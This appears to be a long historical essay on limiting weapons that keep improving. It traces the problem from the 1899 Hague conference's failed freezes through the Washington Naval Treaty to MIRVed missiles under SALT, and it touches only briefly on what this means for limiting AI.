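# Arms control for weapons that keep improving, from the 1899 Hague conference and the interwar naval treaties to MIRVs and AI

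## What does it mean to limit a weapon that keeps improving?

In arms control, states agree to restrain their own weapons in return for restraint by others. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* uses a broad definition that covers agreements on research, production and deployment as well as on use in war. Treaties on peacetime arsenals have mostly worked by counting ships, tons or missile silos. Counting leaves a gap, because engineers keep improving weapons after a treaty has fixed their number.

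Launch Facility Hotel-02, a missile silo near Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, shows the gap. It held a Minuteman I, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with one nuclear warhead. In January 1970 the US Air Force turned Hotel-02 and its neighbouring silos over to a contractor, who removed the old missiles. On 17 April, according to Cuthbertson's *50th Anniversary*, Hotel-02 received the first Minuteman III to enter any silo, and that missile went on alert on 19 August. The new missile could carry three warheads and send each to its own target, an arrangement called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle).

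Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *SALT I Interim Agreement* (1972), named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Article I barred both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers on land after 1 July 1972. Article IV allowed them to modernise and replace the missiles they had. Under those terms Hotel-02 counted as one launcher whether it held the new missile or the old one.

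The 1972 freeze was a quantitative limit, which caps the number or total tonnage of weapons a state may have. A qualitative limit caps or bans characteristics of the weapons themselves, such as size, gun calibre, range, accuracy or number of warheads. The freeze also had a minor qualitative element, since the two delegations agreed that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10–15 per cent. The *SALT II Treaty* of 1979 went further and opened with a pledge to limit strategic arms "quantitatively and qualitatively".

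Either kind of limit needs a unit of account, the thing a treaty counts. SALT I counted launchers. Where nobody can see what an item contains, negotiators use a counting rule, an agreed convention for how much each item counts. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982) describes one from SALT II called "once MIRVed, all MIRVed": if a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. Lowenthal then applied a strict version, which counts each missile as carrying the most warheads ever tested on its type, to the American force. The 550 Minuteman IIIs carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in total. The Air Force had tested the type with seven, so the rule would have counted 3,850. It would also have given both governments a reason to load every missile to the maximum, since the maximum would count against their limits anyway.

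### Two kinds of arms race

When a treaty limits one kind of competition, it pushes rivals towards the kinds it leaves free. This shift is called diversion. With missiles in silos, competition shifted from the number of launchers to the number of warheads on each. Whether diversion is bad depends on which kind of competition is more dangerous, and the best-known answer comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington.

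Huntington (1958) wrote in *Arms Races* that a state can add to its military power by building more of the weapons it has or by replacing them with better ones. Most arms races involve both, but he thought a mainly quantitative race was more likely to end in war. He compared it to a marathon of no fixed length. The side with more resources and resolve pulls ahead and stays ahead, and a rival that sees itself falling behind may prefer to fight while it still can. He compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, because a new weapon makes everyone's old ones less valuable. When Britain introduced the all-big-gun battleship Dreadnought, it had 63 battleships of the older kind to Germany's 26. By 1908, Britain had authorised twelve ships of the new kind and Germany nine.

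Rivals also tend to develop the same weapons at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen weapon only ten months after. Rapid innovation therefore tends to bring rivals closer to parity, and Huntington reasoned that a race in quality makes war less likely to the extent that equality of power does.

He also argued that a race in numbers is a heavier burden at home than a race in quality. It takes money and men out of civilian life year after year, and governments have to stir up hostility to keep the public willing, until war can seem no worse than continuing the race. A race in quality mainly moves resources from old weapons to new ones and involves scientists more than the mass of the population. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden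 ships. It fell again across the Dreadnought years, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, though that comparison starts in 1903–04, before the Dreadnought existed.

Huntington concluded from this that governments should cap the number of weapons and let scientists compete, since a ban on, say, intercontinental missiles might set off a race in aircraft and bases. On this view, one benefit of capping numbers was that it diverted competition into quality.

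The evidence for this is thin. Huntington listed thirteen arms races since 1840, and when the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors sorted them by type. Four of the six races they classed as purely quantitative ended in war, but only one of the six mixed races did, the Anglo-German air race of the 1930s. The thirteenth, between the superpowers, was still under way, so the list included no completed race that was purely qualitative. The editors suggested that the causation may run the other way, because a government that expects war soon wants more of whatever it can build now, while one that expects years of peace has time for research. Huntington partly concedes this when he treats a switch from innovation to mass production as a sign that a state intends to fight.

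Two of his claims are also in tension. He held that war is most likely in the opening phase of a race, before the rivals settle into a rhythm, and that rapid innovation keeps starting races afresh. If both are true, a qualitative race should keep returning to the dangerous phase. The economist Thomas Schelling reached a similar worry by considering the technology. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts Schelling's complaint in 1985 that the superpowers had argued over numbers and neglected the race in technology, where better accuracy and more warheads per target could make a disarming first strike look feasible. Equal numbers of launchers offer little reassurance if each side's launchers have become good at destroying the other's.

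### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

The effect of improvement under a cap comes down to one multiplication. Let a treaty fix the number of weapons at N. Let each have quality q on the day of signature, and let quality grow by a fraction g each year. After t years total capability is

C(t) = N · q(1 + g)^t

The treaty holds N still and does nothing about the rest.

The Minuteman force is a worked example, with warheads per silo as the measure of quality. Its 1,000 silos held 1,000 warheads before the conversion to Minuteman III began in January 1970. Spaceline's *Minuteman III Fact Sheet* puts the peak load at 2,100 warheads, which matches 550 missiles with three warheads each and 450 with one. The last Minuteman I missiles had left service by July 1975, so warheads per silo rose from 1 to 2.1 in about five and a half years, the last three of them under the SALT I freeze. That is average growth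 of about 14 per cent a year. To hold total capability constant, a treaty that limits only numbers must lower its cap as fast as quality grows. Holding the Minuteman total at 1,000 warheads would have required cutting the silos to 476 over the same period.

The formula helps explain the problem but forecasts poorly. It treats improvement as smooth, whereas Hotel-02 went from one warhead to three in a single replacement. The 14 per cent is an average over a programme that ended. Extended to January 1980, it gives more than 3,800 warheads in silos that never held more than 2,100. Quality can also go down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III* notes that in 2014 the Air Force reduced its deployed ICBMs to one warhead each under a later treaty, New START.

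A single q also hides the choice of what to measure. The Minuteman III carried three warheads of 170 kilotons each, while the Minuteman II carried one of 1.2 megatons. The newer missile therefore had less than half the total explosive power. Nuclear Weapon Archive rates it at 82 per cent of the older one by equivalent megatonnage, which accounts for the area of damage growing more slowly than yield. Yet it could attack three targets instead of one, and the National Park Service's *Minuteman III Missile* adds that improved guidance reduced the force needed for each. Depending on the measure, the replacement tripled the missile's quality or cut it by more than half, and a treaty limiting total megatonnage would have counted the replacement as a reduction in arms.

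The other side's countermeasures are missing too. The Minuteman III carried more penetration aids, devices to help warheads get past anti-missile defences, and their value depended on the defences the Soviet Union built. Old and new weapons also can't simply be added together, as the British found with their 63 older battleships.

### Seeing the silo and seeing inside it

If quality matters this much, the obvious remedy is to limit it directly. One obstacle is telling whether a rival is complying. Lowenthal distinguishes monitoring, the collection of data, from verification, in which a government assesses the data and decides what they mean. Some data come from national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which work without entering the rival's territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that the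 United States and Russia would run these with or without a treaty because they supply ordinary intelligence. On-site inspection, which puts people or sensors inside the other country, takes place only where an agreement provides for it.

SALT I relied on national technical means alone for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. This suited silos, which are large, fixed and dug in the open. A warship's hull on a slipway is conspicuous for similar reasons. A silo's destruction was also visible, because under the procedures of the time a crew blew it up and filled the hole with dirt. But once a missile is in its launcher, Lowenthal writes, no method short of physical inspection can establish for certain how many warheads it carries.

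Radars and satellites could detect flight tests, in which a MIRVed missile releases its warheads one after another. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that a new system needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. The counting rules therefore used a missile's test record as a proxy for its contents. That record shows how many warheads a type of missile can carry, though an individual missile may carry considerably fewer.

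Inspectors can close that gap. The START treaty of 1991 let them pick a deployed missile at random, at short notice, and confirm that it held no more warheads than its owner had declared. But an inspection that reassures one side may expose the other's weaknesses. Lamberth and Scharre take this trade-off from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. States have often avoided it by limiting something broader than what worries them. Several Cold War treaties, for example, restricted whole classes of missile when the concern was the nuclear payload. Limits on software are even harder to verify, because a state could change the software as soon as the inspectors had left.

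Verification can also lapse while the limits nominally remain. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and both parties then promised to stay within its numerical limits. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) judge that promise difficult to check with all verification activities halted.

### From 1899 to 2026

Attempts to limit weapons that keep improving began well before the missile age. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings of the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938.

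| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1899 | At the Hague conference Russia proposes a freeze on military budgets and on new kinds of weapon. The delegates settle for narrower bans, among them one on expanding bullets. |
| 1922 | The Washington Naval Treaty limits capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), by total tonnage and by size and gun calibre. |
| 1930 | The London Naval Treaty extends limits to cruisers and smaller warships. |
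| 1936 | A second London treaty keeps limits on the size and guns of ships and drops the caps on total tonnage. |
| 1970 | The first Minuteman III goes on alert in Hotel-02. |
| 1972 | SALT I freezes missile launchers, and a companion treaty restricts anti-missile defences. |
| 1979 | The superpowers sign SALT II, which adds limits on MIRVed missiles and new types. It never enters into force. |
| 1987 | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty bans a class of missiles and brings extensive inspection onto US and Soviet soil. |
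| 1991 | START limits warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them. |
| 2011 | New START enters into force. |
| 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. |
| 2023 | Russia suspends New START. |
| 2026 | New START expires in February. |

Several of these agreements limited the quality of weapons. The main question is why some of those limits held for years while others failed almost at once. The answer matters for proposals to limit advanced AI, which becomes more capable even when training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) stays fixed.

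## Why did the 1899 plan to freeze weapons technology fail?

On 24 August 1898 Count Mikhail Muraviev, the Russian foreign minister, gave the foreign diplomats in St Petersburg a circular on behalf of Tsar Nicholas II, inviting their governments to a conference on keeping the peace and halting the growth of armaments. In the text, which Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament* reprints, Muraviev complained that nations were spending fortunes on weapons that "a single new discovery will to-morrow render valueless". The Russians only wanted to stop further growth, as Hawkins notes in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (1986), but the public took this for a plan to disarm.

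On 11 January 1899 Muraviev followed up with a programme of eight points. Four of them dealt with arms:

1. No increase in armies, navies or their budgets for a fixed term, and a study of how to reduce them later.
2. A ban on new firearms of any kind, on new explosives, and on powders stronger than those in use.
3. Limits on the most destructive existing explosives in land war, and a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons.
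4. A ban on submarine torpedo boats in naval war, and a promise to build no more ships with rams, the reinforced bows meant for sinking an enemy by collision.

The other four covered the laws of war, rescue at sea and the peaceful settlement of disputes. The first point set a quantitative limit, and the second set the broadest kind of qualitative limit because it applied to weapons not yet invented.

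### What Russia stood to gain

Best concludes in *Peace conferences and the century of total war* that the Tsar's motives were mixed. Russia was trying to modernise its industry and railways, and it felt the cost of arms more than Germany or Austria-Hungary did. Austria-Hungary was re-equipping its army with new artillery, which Russia hoped to avoid having to match. The Tsar had also seen a book by the railway magnate Ivan Bloch, who argued that new technology had made war pointless; the finance minister, Count Witte, had probably shown it to him. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*, admire Russian diplomacy far more, but they also list the country's economic lag and its long, exposed borders among the reasons for the initiative.

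According to figures in the *Official Messenger*, a Russian government paper, Russia kept more than a million men under arms in peacetime, against 585,000 in Germany. Russia spent about 770 francs a year on each soldier, while Germany spent about 1,160. Freezing army sizes and budgets would have kept Russia's lead in troop numbers, and a ban on new weapons would have stopped richer rivals from spending their money on better equipment.

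The Russian delegates denied any selfish interest. Colonel Gilinsky, their military expert, pointed out that Russia called up less than 30 per cent of its young men while other states took at least twice that share, so Russia was giving up more room to expand its army. Outsiders disagreed about who would benefit. The Spectator thought in January 1899 that Austria-Hungary had the most to gain from freezing armaments at existing levels, although the Austrian press called the plan impractical. One Viennese paper suspected that Russia expected a war soon.

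These suspicions rest on a general argument that a freeze favours whoever is behind. Take two rivals with equally good weapons, one improving them by 5 per cent a year and the other by 2. After ten years the faster improver is about 34 per cent ahead. A freeze would have kept them level, so the slower state gains from it, and gains more the longer it lasts. If a state is already behind, a strict freeze stops it from falling further back but makes its present inferiority permanent, so it will want the right to catch up first. If it gets to catch up, the leader loses its present advantage as well as its future one.

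### Why the German delegate would not count soldiers

The conference opened at The Hague on 18 May 1899 with 26 states present. Gilinsky proposed that for five years no state should increase its military budget or the number of troops it kept at home in peacetime. Colonial troops would be exempt, and he wanted Russian forces in Central Asia and on the Amur treated as colonial.

The German military delegate, Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied on 27 June. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900), written by a member of the American delegation, gives the speech at length. Von Schwarzhoff denied that military spending was ruining Germany, and then objected to using troop numbers as the measure of military strength. He argued that a country's defence also depended on length of service, the training of reserves, railways and fortresses, so any power could leave its troop numbers unchanged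 and still greatly increase its strength by diverting effort to these other areas. Gilinsky conceded part of this, agreeing that a country with poor railways needs a larger army.

Von Schwarzhoff also had a simpler reason. A German law already provided for the army to grow until 1902 or 1903. The Spectator reported that the delegates were stunned and that people already considered the project dead.

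On 30 June the military experts, all except Gilinsky, reported that it would be very difficult to fix troop numbers without also regulating the rest of national defence. Baron Bildt, who spoke for Sweden and Norway, warmly supported the Tsar's aim but objected to the plan because much of the Swedish army still followed a system two centuries old, which his government would not agree to keep for even five more years. The Russian naval plan, which would have capped naval budgets for three years, also failed. Captain Scheine, who wrote it, said the cap could be somewhat above current spending, about 10 per cent above in Russia's case. Britain, France and the United States answered that governments could not commit their parliaments in advance. The only result of these proposals was a unanimous resolution that restricting military spending was extremely desirable.

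### What counts as a new rifle?

Rifles looked like the best candidate for a freeze. The Russians argued that the armies had all adopted similar rifles, so a freeze would leave nobody at a disadvantage. A joint Dutch and Russian motion would have kept every army to its current rifles for five years while allowing improvements that did not change the type or calibre. Von Schwarzhoff asked how much improvement would make a rifle a new type, and who would decide. A government acting honestly would have to show each doubtful model to its rivals and ask their consent. The motion lost ten votes to nine.

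A second Russian text replaced "type" with measurements. A rifle had to weigh at least 4 kilograms, fire no more than 25 shots a minute and have a muzzle velocity of no more than 720 metres a second. There were also minimums for calibre and bullet weight. Von Schwarzhoff went through the limits one at a time, asking whether the 4 kilograms included cartridges and a bayonet, and noting that six armies, Germany's among them, already had lighter rifles. He said that velocity depended on the powder as much as on the rifle, and the delegates had just voted to leave powder unrestricted. The rate of fire, he added, depended on who was shooting. Only four states supported the text, one of them with reservations.

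Captain William Crozier, the American army expert, made the argument that decided the vote on powder. He argued that a new powder might produce more gas at a lower temperature, which would make it more powerful and also wear out guns more slowly. Banning it would therefore work against the Russian aim of saving money. The delegates agreed unanimously that every country should stay free to adopt new powders.

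Naval guns raised the same difficulty. Scheine proposed limits on a gun's calibre, length and muzzle velocity, and a maximum thickness of 14 inches for armour plate. Colonel Coanda of Romania objected that the velocity limit was no use without a limit on the weight of the shell. A shell's energy is half its mass times the square of its velocity, so a heavier shell at the permitted speed would hit harder. If designers could keep increasing the gun's power while the armour stayed fixed, the gun would eventually pierce it. A limit on one characteristic would have worked only if the treaty also limited every other characteristic that could substitute for it.

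The delegates voted first on whether a freeze on field guns should let every army adopt the best guns then in use anywhere. Only six states voted yes. On the freeze itself, no state voted in favour, and Russia abstained. If Russia's motive was to avoid the cost of new artillery, it had little reason to vote in favour. A strict freeze might have left it facing better Austrian guns with its own old ones, and a freeze with a right to catch up would have meant paying for new guns.

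### Fisher, Mahan and the submarine

Vice-Admiral Sir John Fisher, the British naval expert, opposed general limits on naval guns. He said that small nations depended on the quality of their equipment and would not accept restrictions on invention, and that compliance would be hard to supervise. But four small nations, Denmark, the Netherlands, Romania and Siam, voted for a motion to bar radical changes in naval guns and any increase in calibre, while Britain, Germany and the United States helped to defeat it. Fisher also warned that such limits would endanger "civilized peoples" in wars against "savage tribes". Anderson, in *"Jacky" Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference*, traces that phrase to the Admiralty's own position paper, and argues that Fisher, later known as an enemy of all restraint, was following official policy.

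The Admiralty made one exception, for submarines. Captain Custance, its director of intelligence, attacked nearly every item in the Russian programme but recommended banning submarines because they were "the arm of the weaker navy" and threatened British blockades. Fisher therefore supported a ban if every other state accepted it. Four states voted for a ban outright, and five, including Britain and Germany, voted for it on condition that the vote was unanimous. Nine, including France and the United States, voted against. Anderson counts Russia among the supporters, but the conference protocols show that it abstained on its own proposal. Russia also abstained on the proposed ban on ships with rams, which also failed because the vote was not unanimous.

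The United States objected on principle. Crozier told the conference that limits on military inventions did not help the peace of the world and that the United States would generally not support them. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate and a celebrated strategist, applied this reasoning to gas shells and cast the only vote in the naval subcommittee against banning them. He argued that a ban was premature because no such shells existed yet, and that choking an enemy with gas was no crueller than drowning a crew by torpedoing its ship. Fisher had voted for the ban because he thought the weapon was unlikely ever to appear. He later changed his vote, according to Anderson, in exchange for American support on expanding bullets.

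### The three declarations

The conference did adopt three bans on particular weapons, in separate declarations. The first prohibited launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other similar new methods". The subcommittee had wanted a permanent ban, but Crozier persuaded the full committee to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons were then too inaccurate to be militarily useful, and that a short term would let governments reconsider if inventors improved them. Best writes that the bomber was "nearly on the runway" when the second Hague conference met in 1907. In the First World War, airships and aeroplanes bombed cities.

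The second declaration covered gas, but its wording was narrow. The text published by the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) applies to projectiles "the only object of which" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. This arguably fell outside the declaration because the cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides later fired large numbers of gas shells, which the declaration was meant to prevent.

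The declaration on expanding bullets caused the longest argument. These bullets were a response to earlier improvements in rifles. Armies had adopted smaller calibres, which gave bullets a flatter trajectory and made ammunition lighter. The new British bullet was 8 millimetres wide and had about half the cross-section of the 12-millimetre one it replaced. General Sir John Ardagh told the committee that the new bullet often failed to stop a charging man. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, had therefore made a version with part of its lead core exposed, so that it spread on impact.

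The proposed ban described how expanding bullets were built, including jackets that did not cover the whole core or had cuts in them. Crozier wanted to ban any bullet that caused more injury than it took to put a man out of action. He argued that calibres might keep shrinking, and that designers would then look for other ways to make up for the weaker effect of smaller bullets, which a list of construction details would miss. This was a good argument about a changing technology, but his test would have been hard to apply, since each army would judge for itself how much injury was enough. The committee kept the original text by twenty votes to two, with Britain and the United States opposed.

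The declaration against expanding bullets was the most durable. The main armies fought the war with standard rifle bullets that were not designed to expand, although governments accused each other of breaches. *Against the laws of humanity* argues that the ban is still important because many legal instruments grew out of it. Its supporters also gave up very little, since the bullet in dispute was a British one designed for colonial wars. Best sees the same pattern in later bans on specific weapons, which succeeded where the major powers could persuade themselves that they did not need the weapon.

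### Which explanation fits the votes?

Delegates talked most about definition, and "new" was hard to define, but better drafting would not have won over the great powers other than Russia. The conference also rejected proposals that were easy to define, such as bans on submarines and on automatic rifles, which reload themselves. Nine states voted to ban automatic rifles, six voted against and six abstained. Russia was the only great power in favour. The last Dutch motion on rifles would have permitted any improvement to existing rifles and let states with obsolete ones adopt current models. It still failed, despite winning ten votes to eight, and the eight included every great power except Russia.

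Verification mattered even less to the outcome, because the conference hardly discussed it. In the one notable exchange, recounted by Best, a Dutch delegate said it would insult the honour of states to suppose them capable of breaking faith. Ardagh expressed polite doubt, and the senior German delegate agreed that nobody was questioning anyone's good faith. The conference adopted the three declarations even though they provided no means of inspection. A general freeze would have needed inspections, particularly for powders and explosives, but the plan failed before anyone had to design them.

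Unequal starting positions explain more, including Bildt's refusal and the vote on field guns, but they don't explain why the great powers refused to freeze rifles, where their armies were roughly equal. States divided over rifles according to how well they expected to do in the next round of invention. Countries with strong industries wanted to remain free to adopt a better rifle, even if they had no immediate plan to do so. In 1912 a German artillery general, von Deines, observed that armies were still keeping their existing models. Each feared the enormous cost of re-equipping millions of men, and feared that if it moved first, others would copy its design and improve on it. Cost and caution had kept rifles fairly stable without a treaty, but every government remained free to change its mind. The United States was similarly unwilling to give up a technical lead when it considered a ban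 on MIRVs in 1969–70.

That freedom seemed so valuable because governments had not settled their political disputes. Muraviev's programme excluded all questions about political relations between states and the order established by treaties, so the conference could not address the disputes the armies were there to fight over, such as France and Germany's over Alsace-Lorraine. Holls wrote that agreeing to limit arms meant promising to be "more or less unready" in a national crisis, and that governments would not promise this while they still expected such crises.

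Earlier agreements support him. In 1817, after the War of 1812, Britain and the United States agreed to keep only one vessel each on Lake Ontario, of no more than 100 tons and armed with one 18-pounder gun. By 1909 the United States had ten armed vessels with 72 guns on the Great Lakes and Canada had one ship, yet the Canadian government still considered itself bound. The two countries had stopped expecting to fight each other. In 1856, the victors of the Crimean War made Russia accept limits on the number and size of its warships in the Black Sea. Those terms were just as precise, but Russia renounced them in 1870.

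Three years after the Hague conference, Argentina and Chile agreed to limit their navies and to arbitrate their disputes. They gave up the warships they had under construction and promised that for five years neither would enlarge its fleet without giving the other eighteen months' notice. They did not try to freeze naval technology, and they exempted vessels built purely for coastal defence, including submarines.

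## What did the Washington Naval Treaty limit, and did the limits hold?

In 1922 five naval powers agreed by treaty to limit both the number and the quality of a major weapon, which the delegates at The Hague had refused to do. The weapon was the capital ship, which had been growing quickly. The American battleship Delaware, completed in 1910, displaced 20,000 tons. The British Hood, completed ten years later, displaced 41,200 tons. It was a battlecruiser, a type that was faster but more thinly armoured than a battleship.

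### The building programmes of 1916–21

In 1916 the US Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, along with about 140 smaller vessels. By November 1921 the shipyards had finished one of the sixteen battleships and battlecruisers. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) puts the amount already spent on the other fifteen at more than $330 million. President Warren Harding called the Washington conference, and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, chaired it.

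Japan was planning an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain still had the largest navy, but it had designed nearly all its capital ships before the battle of Jutland in 1916, which exposed weaknesses in the older designs. The Admiralty calculated that by 1925 Britain would have one post-Jutland ship, the United States twelve and Japan eight. According to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), the Admiralty asked for eight new ships at a cost of £84 million, as much as the navy's entire budget for 1920–21. The cabinet let it start preparatory work on four. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the navy, defended them partly as something to bargain with in future talks.

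Money was short, and the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023). Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the Japanese navy minister, thought Japan had no hope of outbuilding the United States. The American position was weaker than it looked to Japan, because senators had pushed President Harding into calling the conference and Congress might never have paid to finish the ships authorized in 1916.

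### Hughes's proposal

Hughes opened the conference on 12 November 1921. He read out part of the Tsar's 1898 circular, then said what each of the three largest navies should scrap. The American admirals had wanted to keep building until the fleets reached agreed ratios. According to Kansas State University, they proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain, and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes proposed ceilings half as high and wanted everyone to stop building immediately.

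Japan objected to two parts of the plan. It wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage, but Hughes offered 60. It also wanted to keep the Mutsu, a newly completed battleship with 16-inch guns. Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for the ship, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog. The other powers let Japan keep the Mutsu. To keep the balance among the newest ships, the United States then completed two more and Britain built two.

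In return for accepting 60 per cent, Japan got a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, but not Hawaii or Singapore. The nearest base that Britain or the United States could still develop was Singapore, which Hall puts more than 3,000 miles from Japan. A fleet needs docks and fuel near where it fights, so the ban made Japan's smaller tonnage worth more in its own waters. The conference also took up political disputes in East Asia. Muraviev had kept such questions off the programme in 1899, but Hughes argued that settling them would support the naval agreement.

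### The terms

The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships and of aircraft carriers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Eventual cap | Cap on carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
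| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The figures of 525,000, 315,000 and 175,000 tons were caps on replacement tonnage, though they are often given as the size of the fleets in 1922. The navies would reach the caps only as new ships replaced old ones, a process due to last until 1942. At the start, Britain was well above its cap and Japan was slightly below.

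The main limits on quality were 35,000 tons for new capital ships and 16 inches for the guns of any capital ship. Britain could keep the larger Hood because it was already built. The size limit was a real cut, since the four battlecruisers Britain had ordered would have averaged 43,000 tons. Combined with the cap on total tonnage, it prevented a navy from building either a few giant ships or an unlimited number of smaller ones. The two limits together allowed the United States and Britain fifteen ships each of the maximum size, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

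The treaty barred its signatories from laying down new capital ships until November 1931, except for two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. After that, they could replace a ship once it was twenty years old.

The treaty listed by name the capital ships each navy could keep. This avoided the question of what counts as a new type, which had defeated the rifle freeze in 1899. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every other capital ship, built or building, by sinking it, breaking it up or, for one ship per navy, converting it into a target. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to remove the ships' guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to finish disposing of them. A few ships had later deadlines, including Delaware, which the United States would dispose of once the two extra American battleships were ready.

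The treaty limited carriers to 27,000 tons each, but each navy could also build two of up to 33,000 tons, using hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. No carrier could have guns larger than 8 inches, so a navy could not add a flight deck to a battleship and classify it as a carrier. The drafters seem to have expected carriers to improve quickly, because they classed the existing ones as experimental and let navies replace them at any age. The treaty limited other surface warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build.

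The treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. The United States had to call a conference after eight years to consider whether "technical and scientific developments" required changes.

### A ton without fuel

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. Displacement increases as the ship loads oil or shells, and in 1922 each navy had its own system for measuring it. Because the treaty set limits in tons, it needed a common system.

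The delegates agreed to measure ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No ship could put to sea in that condition, but the Americans objected to including a fixed share of each ship's fuel. Naval Gazing explains that American ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italian ships could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American designer would have to give up guns or armour to carry enough of it. Leaving fuel out reduced this handicap but didn't remove it, because a long-range ship still needed a larger hull to hold its fuel, and the hull's weight counted towards the limit.

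The definition left navies room to understate a ship's weight. It included equipment "intended to be carried in war", and only the ship's owner knew for certain what that was. Some ships had layers of liquid in their sides to absorb torpedo explosions. According to Naval Gazing, a navy could keep these spaces dry most of the time and leave the liquid out of the ship's official weight. Ships completed before the treaty kept their old national tonnage ratings, so the 1922 totals combined tonnages measured in different ways. France and Italy used metric tons, which are 1.6 per cent lighter than the treaty's ton of 2,240 pounds.

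Standard displacement also did not account for much of what made a ship powerful. The tonnage limit restricted a ship's quality, but two ships of 35,000 tons could still differ greatly in speed, armour and gun accuracy. A lighter engine of the same power, for example, would let a ship carry more armour at the same official weight. The powers still found the measure useful enough to extend it to all surface vessels of war in the 1930 London treaty, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

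### Improving the ships the navies kept

With new construction stopped, the navies had good reason to improve their existing ships, but the treaty allowed this only to protect them against air and submarine attack. Navies could strengthen decks against bombs and add bulges (outer hulls along the waterline that absorb torpedo explosions), provided this added no more than 3,000 tons per ship. They could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or "general type of mounting" of the main guns. France and Italy were allowed to change more, and Britain could finish work it had begun on the battlecruiser Renown.

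Using the full allowance on all eighteen American ships would have added 54,000 tons, about a tenth of the fleet's weight and as much as one and a half new battleships. Defence against aircraft was also hard to separate from preparation for a gun battle. Naval Gazing points out that thicker decks helped against shells too, because shells fired from long range come down steeply.

The longest dispute was over how far the guns could tilt upwards. Aircraft could now report where shells fell, so ships could usefully fire at targets far beyond their own crews' sight. The guns on thirteen of the older American battleships could reach only about 20,000 yards, and the navy thought firing could be effective at over 30,000. Tilting the guns higher would extend their range while leaving their calibre and number as the treaty required.

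In March 1923 Congress voted $6.5 million to increase the elevation of the navy's guns, after the Navy Department wrongly reported that Britain was already doing the same. Papers Past's *Naval Gun Elevations*, a newspaper account from the time, records Hughes's public admission of the error. Britain argued that the change was reconstruction, which the treaty prohibited, and its government told Parliament that it had raised the matter with the United States and was doing so with Japan (Hansard, 1924). Hughes's view in January 1925 was that the change was legal but might encourage competition. Papers Past's *Divergent Opinion* adds that Japan also considered it legal. In *Excerpts of the President's News Conference* (1925), President Calvin Coolidge opposed the change whatever the treaty's wording allowed. He thought limitation depended on public support and would fail if countries looked for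 technical loopholes.

The American guns stayed as they were until at least 1927. The navy raised them later, as the blog Naval Gazing records, although it reverses the British and American positions in the original dispute.

Japan began rebuilding its four Kongo-class battlecruisers in 1924. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes this first round as within the treaty's terms. The navy strengthened the decks and underwater protection but could not alter the engines, so the heavier ships lost speed. In 1930 the powers agreed informally that modernisation could go further. Japan then rebuilt Fuso and Yamashiro from 1930 to 1935, followed by its four newest battleships, and reconstructed three of the Kongos a second time. The book questions how much safer the work made the ships, since the old designs limited what extra plating and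 bulges could do. The treaty's pause in battleship construction had still diverted a good deal of money and engineering from new battleships to old ones.

### How well the limits held

The three largest navies kept to the limits on new capital ships until the treaty expired. Between 1922 and the end of 1936, the only capital ships they laid down were Britain's Nelson and Rodney, which the treaty allowed. The London treaty of 1930 extended the building pause to 1936 and brought some of the reductions forward. Japan went from ten capital ships to nine by removing part of Hiei's armour and guns and using it for training.

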